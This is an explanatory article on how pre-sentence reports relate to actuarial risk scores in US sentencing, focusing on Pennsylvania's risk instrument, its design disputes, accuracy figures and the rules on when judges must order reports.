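# Pre-sentence investigation reports as a check on risk scores: when judges order them and why some never do

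## What a pre-sentence report is and how risk scores reach the judge

A pre-sentence report is a probation officer's written or oral account of the offence and the defendant, prepared for the sentencing judge. Many courts in the United States call it a pre-sentence investigation report, or PSI. A risk score is a number computed from recorded facts about a defendant, representing the rate at which similar people reoffended. Some court systems use both and expect the report to correct the score or add what it omits. Pennsylvania has written this expectation into law. A 2010 statute required the state's sentencing commission to adopt a risk instrument, which has been in effect since July 2020. According to the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Risk Assessment* page, one use of the instrument is to indicate whether a case needs a fuller assessment or a pre-sentence report.

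Pre-sentence reports are much older than risk scores. The legal scholar O'Leary (2024), in *Supervising Sentencing*, traces them in the United States to the Progressive Era, roughly the late 1890s through the 1920s. Reformers then saw crime as something like an illness and wanted the report to give the judge a diagnosis. By the 1980s American courts had largely abandoned this medical view, but they kept the report and now justify it as a way to fit the sentence to the individual as well as to the crime. Robinson and Wolcke (2025), in *Pre-Sentence Reports*, begin the history in England and Wales with the Police Court Missionaries of the late nineteenth century. The early reports were pleas for leniency, while today's focus on the offence, the risk of reoffending, and the problems that might lead to it.

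### One case from conviction to sentence

When a defendant in Pennsylvania pleads guilty, the influence of a pre-sentence report depends on the kind of plea. In a negotiated plea, the defence and prosecution have already agreed on a sentence. The judge can reject the agreement, but, as O'Leary notes, a judge who accepts one with binding terms must impose the agreed sentence. A report then has little left to influence. In an open plea, the judge chooses the sentence within the limits of the law, as after a guilty verdict at trial. A report matters more when the judge has more discretion. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) made a similar distinction for the risk score, exempting negotiated pleas.

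The judge should generally pass sentence within 90 days of the plea or verdict, according to commentary in the Pennsylvania Code and Bulletin. Before then, the court prepares a guideline sentence form, which applies the state's advisory sentencing guidelines to the case. Under the Pennsylvania Code, the court enters the defendant's prior record and then every offence awaiting sentence into the Commission's software, which produces the form. The software also computes a risk score. If the score is unusually low or high, the form carries the words "Additional Information Recommended". Under *Section 305.5* of the Code, the judge sees this notation but not the risk category behind it. If the score is in the middle range, the form carries no notation.

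The judge then decides whether to order a report. The Pennsylvania Code's *Rule 702. Aids in Imposing Sentence* allows one in any case, and a psychiatric or psychological examination as well. The notation is only advice, so the judge may instead go straight to sentencing. If the judge orders a report, a probation officer interviews the man, collects records about him and writes it. The judge, the prosecution and the defence all receive the report, which stays out of the public record. Either side may allege a factual inaccuracy, and under *Rule 703* the judge must order that each one found be corrected. At the hearing, the man may speak, and both lawyers may present information and argument. The Pennsylvania Code's *Section 305.3* requires the judge to consider any additional information received and to record whether there was any.

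### Who writes the report and what goes into it

O'Leary surveyed the statutes and court rules of all fifty states and obtained nearly 200 internal policy documents from probation and parole agencies. Every state provides for pre-sentence reports in at least some felony cases. In every state but Delaware, officers of the agencies that supervise people on probation and parole write the reports.

State laws on what a report must contain are broad. Thirty-nine states require the defendant's criminal record, 32 the effect on the victim, 30 the defendant's finances and 28 the circumstances of the offence. About twenty ask for work history, and nearly as many for education or family background. Pennsylvania's rule is shorter than most. The report must cover the offence and the defendant's character in enough detail to help the judge decide, and must include a victim impact statement. Guidance in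 England and Wales is more demanding. According to Robinson and Wolcke, a report there should analyse the pattern of past offending, the likelihood of reoffending and the risk of serious harm, assess the defendant's needs, and propose a sentence. Officers there take about 15 working days to write the fullest kind of report and can deliver an oral one within an hour.

Officers in the United States work mainly from an interview with the defendant and law enforcement records. The usual template has space for the defendant's version of the crime and an "official version", which the officer summarises from police reports and charging documents. Agencies do not ask officers to reinvestigate the crime by questioning witnesses or looking for video, but they commonly ask them to seek the defendant's permission to obtain medical and school records. A report may therefore add little to the police file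 about the crime but a good deal about the defendant's life.

His defence lawyer will also describe that life to the judge, and the two accounts may overlap, but the lawyer speaks for one side and can choose the facts that favour a lighter sentence. American courts treat the probation officer as neutral. O'Leary disputes this, arguing that agency policies direct officers to focus on blame and danger, and that calling them neutral shields that choice from criticism. O'Leary's evidence consists of rules, questionnaires and templates. Finished reports are mostly confidential, so this evidence shows more about what agencies ask for than about what officers write.

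Most courts hold that the defendant has no constitutional right to have counsel present at the interview. A judge may treat silence in the interview as a sign that the defendant lacks remorse. Under *Williams v. New York*, a 1949 US Supreme Court decision, defendants have no right to cross-examine the people whose statements the officer collected. Defence lawyers therefore do much of their work on the report after the officer has finished it.

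### How a points-based score works

A risk score is based on data about people whose later conduct is already known. According to the Pennsylvania Code's *Section 305.2*, the Commission built Pennsylvania's score by checking which of 131,055 people sentenced between 2004 and 2006 reoffended within three years. Its analysts first tested each recorded fact separately for a link with reoffending. They then used logistic regression, which estimates how much each fact changes the odds of an outcome while holding the other facts constant. The facts that still helped to predict reoffending became risk factors: age, gender, the number and type of past convictions, the type of the current offence, whether there are several current convictions, and any juvenile record. Each factor carries points (being male adds one), and a defendant's score is the total. The risk attached to a score is the share of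 previously sentenced people with that score who reoffended.

*Assessing Risk* (2019), an article on sentencing in Virginia, defines a risk factor as any item that comes before the outcome and correlates with it, whether or not it causes it. Virginia's scale for larceny uses five factors: age at the time of the offence, gender, earlier adult felony convictions, earlier adult imprisonment, and whether the person was on probation or under some similar legal restraint. A judge cannot learn from the total score why someone steals or what might stop it. Two men of the same age with the same record get the same score, even if one has found steady work since his arrest and the other has started using heroin.

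The meaning of a score also depends on what its makers counted as reoffending. Virginia counted a new felony conviction within three years of release. The Pennsylvania Code's *Section 305.1* counts a rearrest for a felony or misdemeanour within three years, if it happens in Pennsylvania and leads to a conviction. Shoplifting therefore counts the same as a violent felony. The Commission tried a separate scale for crimes against a person but dropped it because fewer than 5 per cent of people committed one and the scale wrongly flagged too many who did not.

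Within those limits, the scores separate groups that reoffend at different rates. Among Virginia's drug offenders, 12 per cent of the low-risk group reoffended, against 44 per cent of the rest. Among property offenders, the figures were 19 and 38 per cent. But 62 of every 100 higher-risk property offenders had no new felony conviction, and a judge cannot identify them from the score.

Pennsylvania's figures show how far the reading depends on the direction of the question. In one test the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing divided 45,852 people into two groups of almost equal size and compared the labels with what happened:

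| Label | Did not reoffend | Reoffended | Share who reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 19,431 | 3,507 | 15% |
| High risk | 10,967 | 11,947 | 52% |
| Everyone | 30,398 | 15,454 | 34% |

Reviewers at Carnegie Mellon University, using similar figures, objected that the high-risk label was wrong about half the time. The Commission answered that the instrument had labelled 77 per cent of people who reoffended as high risk and 64 per cent of those who did not as low risk. Both calculations are correct. The Commission's percentages are useful for judging the instrument as a whole, but they describe people whose outcomes are already known. A judge at sentencing would have the label but not the outcome, so the relevant figure is the 52 per cent of people labelled high risk who reoffended. That is well above the 34 per cent reoffending rate for everyone, but still close to an even chance.

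### Four generations of assessment

A points score of this kind is one of several ways to assess a defendant. The Pennsylvania Code contains the Commission's definitions of four, which people in the field call generations:

| Generation | Name | Basis | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Professional judgment | The assessor's training and experience | An opinion about the person |
| Second | Risk assessment | Fixed facts: criminal justice history and demographics | An estimate of the risk of reoffending |
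| Third | Risk-needs assessment | Fixed facts plus changeable ones, such as relationships, work and drug use | An estimate of risk, and a list of needs for treatment and supervision to address |
| Fourth | Risk-needs-responsivity assessment | Fixed and changeable facts | Matching the level of service to the risk, aiming treatment at the needs, and shaping the sentence to the person's learning style, motivation, abilities and strengths |

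"Needs" here means criminogenic needs, the Commission's term for problems connected with a person's offending, such as addiction. "Responsivity" is how a person is likely to respond to a programme. By these definitions, the Pennsylvania and Virginia scores are both second-generation.

Older generations of assessment are still used alongside newer ones. An officer who writes that a defendant seems sincere is using first-generation judgment, perhaps on the same page as a third-generation assessment. A report does not have to contain an assessment. The Criminal Procedural Rules Committee's *Proposed Amendment of Pa.R.Crim.P. 702* (2025) would add a comment to Pennsylvania's rule stating that judges may order a risk-needs assessment with or without a report. When the Commission examined Pennsylvania's reports before adopting its instrument, it found that judges ordered them in fewer than a third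 of cases, that their quality varied by county, and that they rarely covered needs or responsivity. In the Commission's 2019 draft, the notation on the form would have recommended a fourth-generation report by name. The adopted wording calls only for "additional information", which an ordinary report can provide.

### Three places for the score

In Pennsylvania, an unusually low or high risk score puts the notation on the form, and the judge may respond by ordering a pre-sentence report. In Wisconsin, the score is printed in the report itself. For example, the officer preparing a report on a defendant named Eric Loomis included ratings from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. In Virginia, the score is on a separate worksheet among the sentencing guideline papers, and a low enough total leads to a recommendation for an alternative sentence, served wholly or partly outside prison.

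How a pre-sentence report acts as a check on the risk score differs by state. Pennsylvania's judges never see the score, so they can't compare the report with it. The report takes the score's place and guards against sentencing with too little information. The Pennsylvania Bar Association, which proposed hiding the scores, conceded that judges might still have an inkling of whether a defendant had scored high or low, and a judge who has read the criminal record can often guess which. A judge who doesn't order a report gets only that inkling from the risk assessment process.

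In Wisconsin, the pre-sentence report contains both the COMPAS score and the officer's narrative, so the judge can compare them. The state's supreme court accepted COMPAS scores partly because judges have the information and discretion to disagree with them, according to the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *State v. Loomis*. But COMPAS draws on an interview with the defendant and the criminal record, which are also the officer's two main sources. The narrative and the score may therefore agree because they rest on the same facts, and the judge cannot tell how much they overlap because the COMPAS formula is a trade secret. Kentucky law also requires pre-sentence reports to include assessment results, and in England and Wales every kind of report draws on structured risk tools.

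Virginia publishes its risk instrument, so a judge or defence lawyer can see which facts went into the total and which did not. The check on the state's score is whatever else reaches the judge, including a pre-sentence report if there is one.

Under any of these arrangements, a report can test a score only if it contains information that the score lacks. If it only repeats the defendant's age, convictions and current charge, the judge may feel surer without having learned anything. Pennsylvania's score counts only convictions in Pennsylvania, so an officer who searches national records may find others. The Criminal Procedural Rules Committee gives the example of a military veteran with a brain injury, whose service a report would typically disclose. Without a report, the judge depends on the defendant to mention it, and the injury may never have been diagnosed.

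New information does not always improve a prediction, since an officer's impression can be wrong where the score was right. The Pennsylvania Code cites research that judges tend to overestimate risk, and that professional judgment informed by actuarial data is more accurate than either alone. Pennsylvania judges see the report but not the score, so they can combine the two only if the report includes its own actuarial assessment.

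## How Pennsylvania's risk instrument picks the cases that need a report

Pennsylvania's legislature ordered a risk instrument for sentencing in 2010 and left most of the design to the state's sentencing commission. Under the Pennsylvania Statutes' *Adoption of risk assessment instrument*, judges may use it to evaluate the relative risk that a defendant will reoffend and threaten public safety. The prison population was rising, and legislators wanted alternatives to prison for people who did not threaten public safety, according to the Associated Press's *New risk-analysis approved for use by Pennsylvania judges* (2019). The Commission published five proposals between April 2015 and July 2019 and adopted an instrument that September. Over those years, it changed its definition of reoffending, the number of scales and the cut-offs between risk groups. It also removed nearly all of the instrument's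 output from what judges see.

The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing kept its plan to flag both ends of the scale through these changes. Guideline ranges in Pennsylvania depend on a score for the seriousness of the offence and another for the prior record. The Commission found both high-risk and low-risk people at every combination of the two, so a judge cannot tell them apart from the guidelines alone. The guidelines also let judges choose among several kinds of sentence. The Commission reasoned that programmes combining supervision with treatment work best for people with high risk and many needs, while people with low risk and few needs may be candidates for diversion. The risk score does not measure needs, and the Commission thought it most worthwhile to find out about them for defendants far from the average. Mark Bergstrom, its executive director, hoped this would reduce unnecessary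 imprisonment of low-risk people and increase rehabilitation, according to Law360's *Coin Toss*.

### From seven facts to a score

The software produces the score from past convictions in the state courts' records and other facts the court has already entered for the guidelines. Nobody interviews the defendant or fills in an extra form.

The Pennsylvania Code's *Preliminary provisions* defines the seven factors, and the definitions affect who gets points. Prior convictions are counted by case, not by crime, because one tracking number covers a whole set of charges. A man convicted of four burglaries in a single case counts as having one prior conviction. Probation without verdict, a diversion programme, counts as a conviction. A finding of guilt in juvenile court can add points even after it has lapsed under the sentencing guidelines. Only the most serious current offence counts towards the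 offence-type factor.

The points add up to a score between 0 and 18. Age adds from 0 points for defendants over 49 to 5 for those under 21, according to *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023), an interview study of Pennsylvania judges. Men get 1 point for gender. The other five factors, which all concern the criminal record and the current charges, can therefore add at most 12.

Suppose two men, aged 20 and 55, commit a burglary together. They have identical records, and the records and the burglary are worth 3 points.

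| | Man of 20 | Man of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 5 | 0 |
| Gender | 1 | 1 |
| Record and current offence (assumed) | 3 | 3 |
| Score | 9 | 4 |
| Risk category | Typical | Low |
| Guideline form | No recommendation | "Additional Information Recommended" |

The form recommends more information only about the older man. If the two had longer records that, together with the burglary, were worth 7 points, their scores would be 13 and 8. Only the younger man would then be high risk and get the notation. The instrument can never classify a defendant under 21 as low risk, even a woman with no record, because age alone brings the score to 5.

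### Where the cut-offs lie

The final categories are as follows:

| Category | Score | Share of people | Notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0–4 | About 18% | Yes |
| Typical risk | 5–11 | About 78% | No |
| High risk | 12–18 | About 4% | Yes |

"Low" and "high" risk are relative to other defendants. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing at first drew the two lines one standard deviation below and above the average score. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and in a bell-shaped distribution about 68 per cent of people fall within one of the average.) Typical scores then ran from 5 to 9, with about 16 per cent of people in each of the outer groups. The Commission liked this rule because it fitted the statute's words "relative risk", and because members did not have to negotiate over how many mistaken high-risk labels to accept. But in 2019 they raised the upper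 line from 10 to 12, which cut the high-risk group to about a quarter of its former size.

Witnesses at the public hearings had raised constitutional concerns about adding a point for being male, and the Commission asked outside reviewers to test the scale without it. In the Commission's data, 35 per cent of men and 26 per cent of women reoffended. With the point and a high-risk cut-off of 10, 30.5 per cent of women were classed as low risk and 7.9 per cent as high risk. Without the point, the cut-offs were lowered by one, so no man changed category, but the share of women at low risk fell to 17.3 per cent and the share at high risk rose to 14.0 per cent. Using separate scales for men and women reduced the share of women at low risk further, to 9.8 per cent.

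The Commission kept the point for being male, reasoning that removing it would make the scale less accurate for women and do nothing for men. That reasoning addresses accuracy, but the constitutional concern is that the state treats two people differently because of their sex. The point does have that effect, since a woman with 4 points for her age, record and offence is low risk and gets the notation, while a man with the same 4 points scores 5 and does not.

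### Which cases the instrument covers

The instrument does not apply when the most serious offence is driving under the influence (DUI), but it does apply when a DUI charge accompanies a more serious one. The Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument standards* also exclude contempt of court, violations of protection-from-abuse orders and two kinds of diversion. The instrument also does not apply when a judge revokes someone's probation or parole and resentences them.

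It is less clear whether the instrument applies to negotiated pleas. In April 2018 the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing proposed to start with felony cases after open pleas and trials, then add misdemeanours and negotiated pleas a year later. Its July 2019 proposal excluded negotiated pleas. The adopted rule does not list them among its exclusions. It covers non-DUI defendants who plead guilty or whom a court finds guilty, which on its face includes people with a negotiated sentence. Pruss, however, describes the instrument as applying only after an open plea or a trial.

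Judges have little reason to order reports after a negotiated plea. If a count of how often they act on the notation mixes the two kinds of plea, it would make judges look more indifferent to the notation than they are.

### The accuracy dispute of 2019

In December 2018 the Commission asked Carnegie Mellon University for an outside review. A team of master's students at the university's Heinz College did the review using the Commission's data and reported in May 2019. They judged that the general scale performed moderately well and compared favourably with other widely accepted tools. They measured this by the "area under the curve", the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not.

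The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing accepted two of the students' four recommendations. It agreed to drop the separate scale for crimes against a person and to raise the high-risk cutoff to 12. It refused to remove gender as a factor or to use the general scale only to identify low-risk people. The students had made that last recommendation, their most far-reaching, because 48 per cent of the people labelled high risk had not reoffended.

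The Commission replied with its test on 45,852 people. The table gives the four percentages from that test and, for comparison, the result expected if the same labels had been assigned at random.

| Question | Calculation | Result | By coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of people labelled low risk, how many did not reoffend? | 19,431 ÷ 22,938 | 85% | 66% |
| Of people labelled high risk, how many reoffended? | 11,947 ÷ 22,914 | 52% | 34% |
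| Of people who did not reoffend, how many had the low-risk label? | 19,431 ÷ 30,398 | 64% | 50% |
| Of people who reoffended, how many had the high-risk label? | 11,947 ÷ 15,454 | 77% | 50% |

The ACLU of Pennsylvania, a civil liberties group that campaigned against the instrument, called the high-risk label "no better than a coin toss". The scale did better than a coin toss on all four questions, as the last column shows, but the high-risk label was still wrong for 10,967 people.

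Both sides saw that the low base rate of reoffending explains part of the gap between the two labels. When two people in three do not reoffend, "low risk" is the easier prediction to get right. The low base rate also makes overall accuracy a poor measure. The scale classified 68 per cent of the 45,852 people correctly, but labelling everyone low risk would have been correct for 66 per cent without helping a judge distinguish between them.

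How accurate a label must be depends on its consequences. An error rate of 48 per cent is a strong objection to adding months to a sentence, but a weaker one to asking a probation officer for more information. The Commission defended the high-risk category partly by arguing that judges would no longer see the label. A mistaken flag still takes up the officer's time, and the defendant may wait in jail for the report.

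None of the four percentages describes the instrument that Pennsylvania adopted, because the test had no typical group. It classed half of the people as high risk, while the final cut-offs put about 4 per cent in that category. The students and the Commission agreed that a higher cut-off would make the high-risk label more accurate, so the 52 per cent figure should rise for people with 12 points or more.

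Four per cent of 45,852 people is about 1,830. Even if all of them reoffended, the high-risk category would contain only 12 per cent of the 15,454 people who did, down from 77. By the same reasoning, the low-risk category can contain at most 27 per cent of those who did not reoffend, down from 64. Most people who reoffended, and most who did not, now fall in the typical group, for whom the form recommends nothing.

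In the review, the students also projected how often judges would order reports. They found that rates would become more consistent across counties if judges followed the instrument's flags. Pruss objects that this assumed complete uptake and that the reviewers did not consult the people who would use the instrument or be subject to it. The objection is fair, since the notation is only advice and judges can ignore it.

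### From a full risk summary to a bare notation

The instrument proposed in April 2018 had ten scales. Nine predicted reoffending in general, each for offences of a different seriousness, and the tenth predicted crimes against a person. The software would have given the judge a "Sentence Risk Assessment Summary" rather than just a notation, and the judge would have had to consider it. The summary listed the facts behind the score, the risk category, the reoffending rates at each score and the accuracy of the scale. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing did not intend the score to count for or against the defendant. It wanted the judge to order a fuller report in unusual cases, and saw the detail as a way to be open.

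According to Pruss, the Commission received more than 100 pieces of public testimony between 2017 and 2019, and they were overwhelmingly negative. Speakers at the hearings repeatedly objected that the data carried racial bias and that a label such as "high risk" would lead judges to punish people for a group's record instead of their own.

The racial objection to risk scores begins with policing. The AI Now Institute (2019), a research group that studies the social effects of AI, raised it in a joint statement with a law centre at New York University. Police arrest Black people more often than white people for crimes that both commit at similar rates, such as drug offences, the statement's main example. Black defendants therefore come to court with longer records, and a score that adds points for past convictions rates them as higher risk because of how they were policed.

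The Commission had already made some changes in response. Its 2017 proposal, published with that year's *Proposed 7th Edition Sentencing Guidelines, Amendment 4; Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument*, used arrest data, from which its staff were then removing arrests that a lower court had dismissed. The 2018 version still counted any new arrest as reoffending, along with returns to state prison for breaking the rules of supervision. By July 2019 a new arrest counted only if it led to a conviction. The share of people counted as committing a new crime against a person fell from 11 per cent when measured by arrests to slightly under 5 per cent when measured by convictions. The new definition probably accounts for most of that drop.

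The Commission also left out race and the county of the case, which many commentators saw as a stand-in for race. It reported in the Pennsylvania Code that the finished instrument was about equally accurate across races, and that where accuracy differed, it underestimated the risk of Black defendants.

That finding does not directly answer the objection, because the Commission tested accuracy by comparing scores with later convictions. If police watch one group more closely, its members will collect more convictions both before and after sentencing. The earlier convictions raise their scores, and the later ones make those scores look accurate. Counting only convictions excludes arrests that did not lead to one, but the data still omit offences by people whom the police never stopped. The test supports only the narrower claim that the instrument does not overstate how often Black defendants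 will be convicted again in the current system. It does not address the demands of critics who wanted sentencing to reduce racial disparities.

### The Bar Association's proposal

The labelling objection led to a bigger change in design. The Pennsylvania Bar Association's House of Delegates voted unanimously to recommend that the Commission reject the instrument, but the association also suggested a way to keep it. It argued that judges didn't need to see the risk assessments if the purpose was to get more pre-sentence reports written. An amendment to the state's rules of criminal procedure could let county probation offices prepare reports without waiting for a judge's order, and could forbid the prosecution and defence to disclose the score to the judge.

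In July 2019 the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing adopted the part of the Bar Association's plan about secrecy, replacing the summary with the words "RNR Report Recommended" (RNR stands for risk-needs-responsivity). It did not adopt automatic reports, which the probation office would have prepared when prompted by the score, and which would have required a change to court rules outside the Commission's control. Instead, it only encouraged courts to set up procedures for preparing reports. Judges still had to decide whether to seek one, with less information than before about why it might be worthwhile.

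The July wording drew new objections. The proposal relied on the risk-needs tools that most counties already used, but probation departments had adopted these mainly to decide how closely to supervise people after sentencing. The AI Now Institute argued that a mistake does more harm when it influences a sentence than when it puts someone on the wrong officer's caseload. It added that the counties' tools differed and that Philadelphia's reportedly used a person's zip code, which can reflect race because housing is segregated. It also wanted the state to pay for the reports in full before the instrument took effect, and predicted that they would not get written without the money.

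Before the final vote, the Commission changed the notation again, to "Additional Information Recommended", which left judges to decide whether an ordinary pre-sentence report, a psychiatric evaluation or some other assessment would help. The ACLU of Pennsylvania welcomed the end of the plan to have county officers run a second risk assessment on every flagged defendant. The adopted rules also disavow the use at sentencing of county tools that are secret, were not designed for sentencing, or use fixed facts the Commission had rejected. According to Pruss, the critics won no additional resources for probation departments.

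### What the notation reveals

Of every 100 people with a score, about 22 get the notation, 18 for a low score and 4 for a high one. Before the Commission raised the cutoff for a high score, the two groups were nearly equal, and a judge could have read the notation either way. Now it means low risk in roughly four of five cases.

Judges may read the notation differently. One told Pruss that it might raise concern about how dangerous the defendant is, because people know it comes from a risk tool. Most defendants who get it, however, are rated low risk. The Commission's rules also reject using the instrument to increase punishment, but a judge who never learns the defendant's risk category may not realise that the notation usually points towards leniency.

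The scoring rules sometimes reveal the category. Because nobody under 21 can score below 5, a notation on a 20-year-old's form always means high risk. A woman over 49 gets no points for age or gender and would need every remaining point to reach 12, so a notation on her form almost certainly means low risk. Between those ages, the criminal record is a good guide. Age and gender add at most 6 points, so a high-risk defendant must have at least 6 from past convictions and current charges. A judge who knew these rules could work out much of what the Commission decided to hide, but other judges might guess wrong.

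### Legal status in 2026

The Commission approved the instrument by seven votes to two on 5 September 2019, and the Pennsylvania Bulletin (2019) published it on 21 September. It was to take effect unless the legislature rejected it. Some legislators wanted to go further and repeal the 2010 mandate. Seven Democrats had introduced a Senate bill to do so in March, but it died in committee (LegiScan, *PA SB474*, 2019). A House bill introduced a week after the vote would have struck the risk instrument from the list of things the Commission publishes (Pennsylvania General Assembly, *Pennsylvania 2019 HB1799 Introduced*, 2019). That bill also failed, and the instrument took effect on 1 July 2020. In 2026 the statute still requires the Commission to have one.

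The Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument methodology* required the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing, after the first year of use, to analyse the instrument's impact and publish information on sentencing patterns and race. According to Pruss, the Commission's initial analysis found no effect on sentencing. The Commission must also revalidate the instrument every three years by testing the scale again on newer cases. It now lists a *Revalidation of Pennsylvania's Sentencing Risk Assessment Instrument* among its publications, but the entry gives no date or findings.

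Such a test matters because the scale gives a defendant sentenced in 2026 points based on what happened to people sentenced between 2004 and 2006. Higher scores may still go with more reoffending even if the rate at each score has changed. Since judges never see the rates, a change in them would matter less in Pennsylvania than in a state that prints them in the report. A change in the defendants would have a more direct effect. If they are now older or have shorter records, more of them will score below 5, and the form will recommend additional information in more than 22 cases out of 100.

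## When a judge must, may or need not order a report

The notation on Pennsylvania's guideline form is only advice, so whether a flagged case gets a report depends on older rules. Some jurisdictions require a report after every felony conviction. Others let the judge skip it for a stated reason, and many leave the choice to the judge. O'Leary lists each state's rule, using statutes from various dates between 2018 and 2023. The table's state examples come from that list, except Pennsylvania's. The table runs roughly from the strictest rule to the loosest.

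| Jurisdiction | When a report is due | How the judge may go without one |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | After every felony conviction | No exception listed |
| Federal courts | Before sentence | The judge finds the record sufficient and explains why |
| West Virginia | After every felony conviction | The defendant waives the report, and the judge finds the record sufficient and explains why |
| New York | After every felony conviction | Both sides and the judge agree, in four situations |
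| Ohio | Before probation for a felony | Both sides agree |
| England and Wales | Before a community or prison sentence | The court considers a report unnecessary |
| Pennsylvania | When the judge chooses | The judge gives reasons, in three situations |
| Wisconsin | When the judge chooses, in felony cases | No condition listed |

### Duties to order a report

Twenty-two states require a report in every felony case by default. O'Leary lists no exceptions for eight of them, including Michigan, Illinois and New Jersey. Several others exempt cases in which the judge has nothing to decide. Rhode Island, for example, exempts felonies that carry a mandatory sentence of life without parole.

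The federal rule is almost as strict. OpenJurist's *18 USC Appendix Rule 32* requires the probation officer to investigate and submit a report before the court imposes sentence. The rule makes exceptions if a statute requires otherwise, as in death-penalty hearings, or if the judge finds that the record already contains enough information to "meaningfully exercise" the sentencing power and explains that finding on the record.

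A federal defendant cannot waive the pre-sentence report, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2010 Federal Sentencing Guidelines Manual*. The version of Rule 32 in force from December 1975 allowed a defendant to waive it with the court's permission, as quoted in the 1977 opinion *John Edward McKnabb v. United States*. Congress later removed that option so that judges would have enough information to choose the sentence, according to the Commission's *2001 Federal Sentencing Guideline Manual*.

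Lawyers could still ask a judge to skip the report if the record was sufficient without it. A federal court in Texas had a local rule for such requests, *CrLR32. Sentencing Procedures*, archived online in 2004. It required lawyers to do part of the probation officer's work in their motion by summarising the defendant's conduct, listing past convictions with their dates and outcomes, and calculating the guideline score.

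In some states, whether a report is required depends on the sentence the judge has in mind. In Ohio, a judge must consider a report before putting someone on probation for a felony, unless both sides waive it, but may send the same person to prison without one. The rule guards against releasing a person the judge knows too little about. A Pennsylvania statute in O'Leary's list guards against imprisoning such a person by calling for a report before a prison term of a year or more, unless the court specifically orders otherwise. For misdemeanours, New York requires a report both before probation and before a jail term of more than 180 days.

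These rules also affect whether the judge sees a risk score. In states such as Kentucky and Wisconsin, the score is part of the report, so a judge without a report normally has no score either. Kentucky requires a report after every felony conviction except in capital cases, while Wisconsin leaves the choice to the judge. In Virginia, the score is on a separate worksheet and reports are required only for certain felonies, so a judge can have a score with no report to check it against.

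### Pennsylvania's duty to give reasons

Under Rule 702 of the Pennsylvania Code, the judge may order a report in any case and never has to. But a judge who goes without one must put the reasons on the record in any of these situations:

- the law allows a sentence of a year or more in custody;
- the defendant was under 21 at the time of the conviction or guilty plea;
- no court has sentenced the defendant as an adult before.

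A finding of guilt in juvenile court does not count as an earlier sentence for this purpose. The amendments that the Criminal Procedural Rules Committee proposed in December 2025 would not change any of the three situations.

The first situation is the broadest because it depends on the sentence the law permits, not the one the judge expects to pass. It covers a burglary even if everyone in court expects probation. In the earlier example of two burglars, aged 20 and 55, with the same short record, the guideline form recommends more information only about the older man, but a judge who orders no report must explain the decision in both cases. The younger man's case requires an explanation on two grounds, his age and the possible sentence.

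The notation does not itself create a duty. Because burglary can be punished by a year in custody, a judge who does not order a report on the older burglar must give reasons, but those reasons need not mention the notation.

Pennsylvania's duty is also looser than the federal one. A federal judge must find that the record is good enough. Rule 702 sets no such test, so a judge might cite a crowded calendar or the defendant's wish to be sentenced that day. A defendant can challenge weak reasons on appeal. In the Pennsylvania Superior Court's *Com. v. Grigger* (2025), a defendant complained that the judge had neither ordered a report nor explained why, and had lacked equivalent information. The court noted its earlier holding that a claim of inadequate reasons raises a "substantial question", the threshold for appellate review of a judge's sentencing discretion. That gives judges some reason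 to explain their decision on the record, but only a defendant unhappy with the sentence is likely to challenge the explanation.

### How a duty weakens

Even a strict rule can produce few reports if the lawyers and the judge prefer to skip them. In Missouri the defendant can waive the report. In California a waiver requires both sides to agree and the judge to consent, and the judge must consider whether the report would help with later sentencing questions or with supervision. That condition is sensible because the report goes with the defendant to prison or probation and can affect parole. Neither the defendant nor the prosecutor has to handle the supervision, and both may want to finish the case that day.

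Wyoming does not allow waiver of the report in felony cases, but if both sides consent, the judge may sentence the defendant before receiving it. The state can still use the report later.

In other states, plea agreements remove the duty to order a report. Tennessee requires no report if the two sides have agreed on a specific sentence and the judge accepts it, though the judge may still order one. Texas has a similar exception for agreed prison terms that the judge intends to follow. A report could help the judge decide whether to accept an agreement, but only if it arrives before that decision. A judge who hears only the agreed facts has little basis for deciding whether the sentence is too harsh or too lenient.

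Some jurisdictions also let a judge who would otherwise have to order a report reuse an older one. Hawaii lets the judge skip a new report if an earlier one is less than a year old, and New York allows waiver on similar terms. Arizona makes a new report optional whenever the defendant already has one available, and O'Leary records no age limit. In England and Wales, guidance issued in 2016 encouraged court teams to reuse reports less than a year old, with an oral update where possible. Some teams then searched the court lists in advance for defendants with a recent report and asked their supervising officers for updates.

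An old report is still useful for schooling, childhood and past convictions. It is weakest on recent changes that a risk score also misses, such as a new job, a relapse or the end of a marriage, and it contains no analysis of the new offence. Robinson and Wolcke describe a study by the charity Revolving Doors in which people with experience of probation complained that staff reused old reports with outdated information. The study drew on 141 people and cannot show how common this was. An update from the supervising officer would address much of the complaint.

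The exception for a sufficient record requires the judge to decide that a report would add nothing important before seeing one. A file that thoroughly describes the crime and the criminal record can look complete but omit a brain injury or a sick child at home. West Virginia partly addresses this by requiring the defendant's waiver as well as the judge's finding, so a defendant who knows something is missing can insist on a report.

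That protection depends on the defence lawyer having asked the right questions. O'Leary cites research on courts where defence lawyers told judges about defendants' work and health at settlement conferences when there was no report. But O'Leary warns that public defence is so poor in many places that even a superficial report may be better than what the judge would otherwise hear.

Vermont has an unusual exception that lets judges dispense with the report if the defendant has two or more felony convictions, perhaps because the courts already know these defendants well. Pennsylvania's instrument works in the opposite direction, since a long record can put a defendant in the high-risk group and trigger the notation.

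### What the law leaves to probation agencies

Requiring a report does not determine what it contains. In the provisions O'Leary surveyed, five states, including Arizona and Kentucky, list no required contents, and another seventeen let officers include anything they consider relevant. Probation agencies fill these gaps with their own manuals, questionnaires and templates. O'Leary collected nearly 200 such documents from 48 agencies in 38 states and the District of Columbia, but none from Pennsylvania.

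The agencies sometimes decide matters one would expect a statute to settle. Under Florida's policy, officers are to list every past arrest, including sealed ones, while Vermont's policy limits the criminal history to convictions. Two defendants with the same past can therefore have quite different reports. A judge who used a Florida report to test a score based on convictions would also be considering arrests that never led to a conviction.

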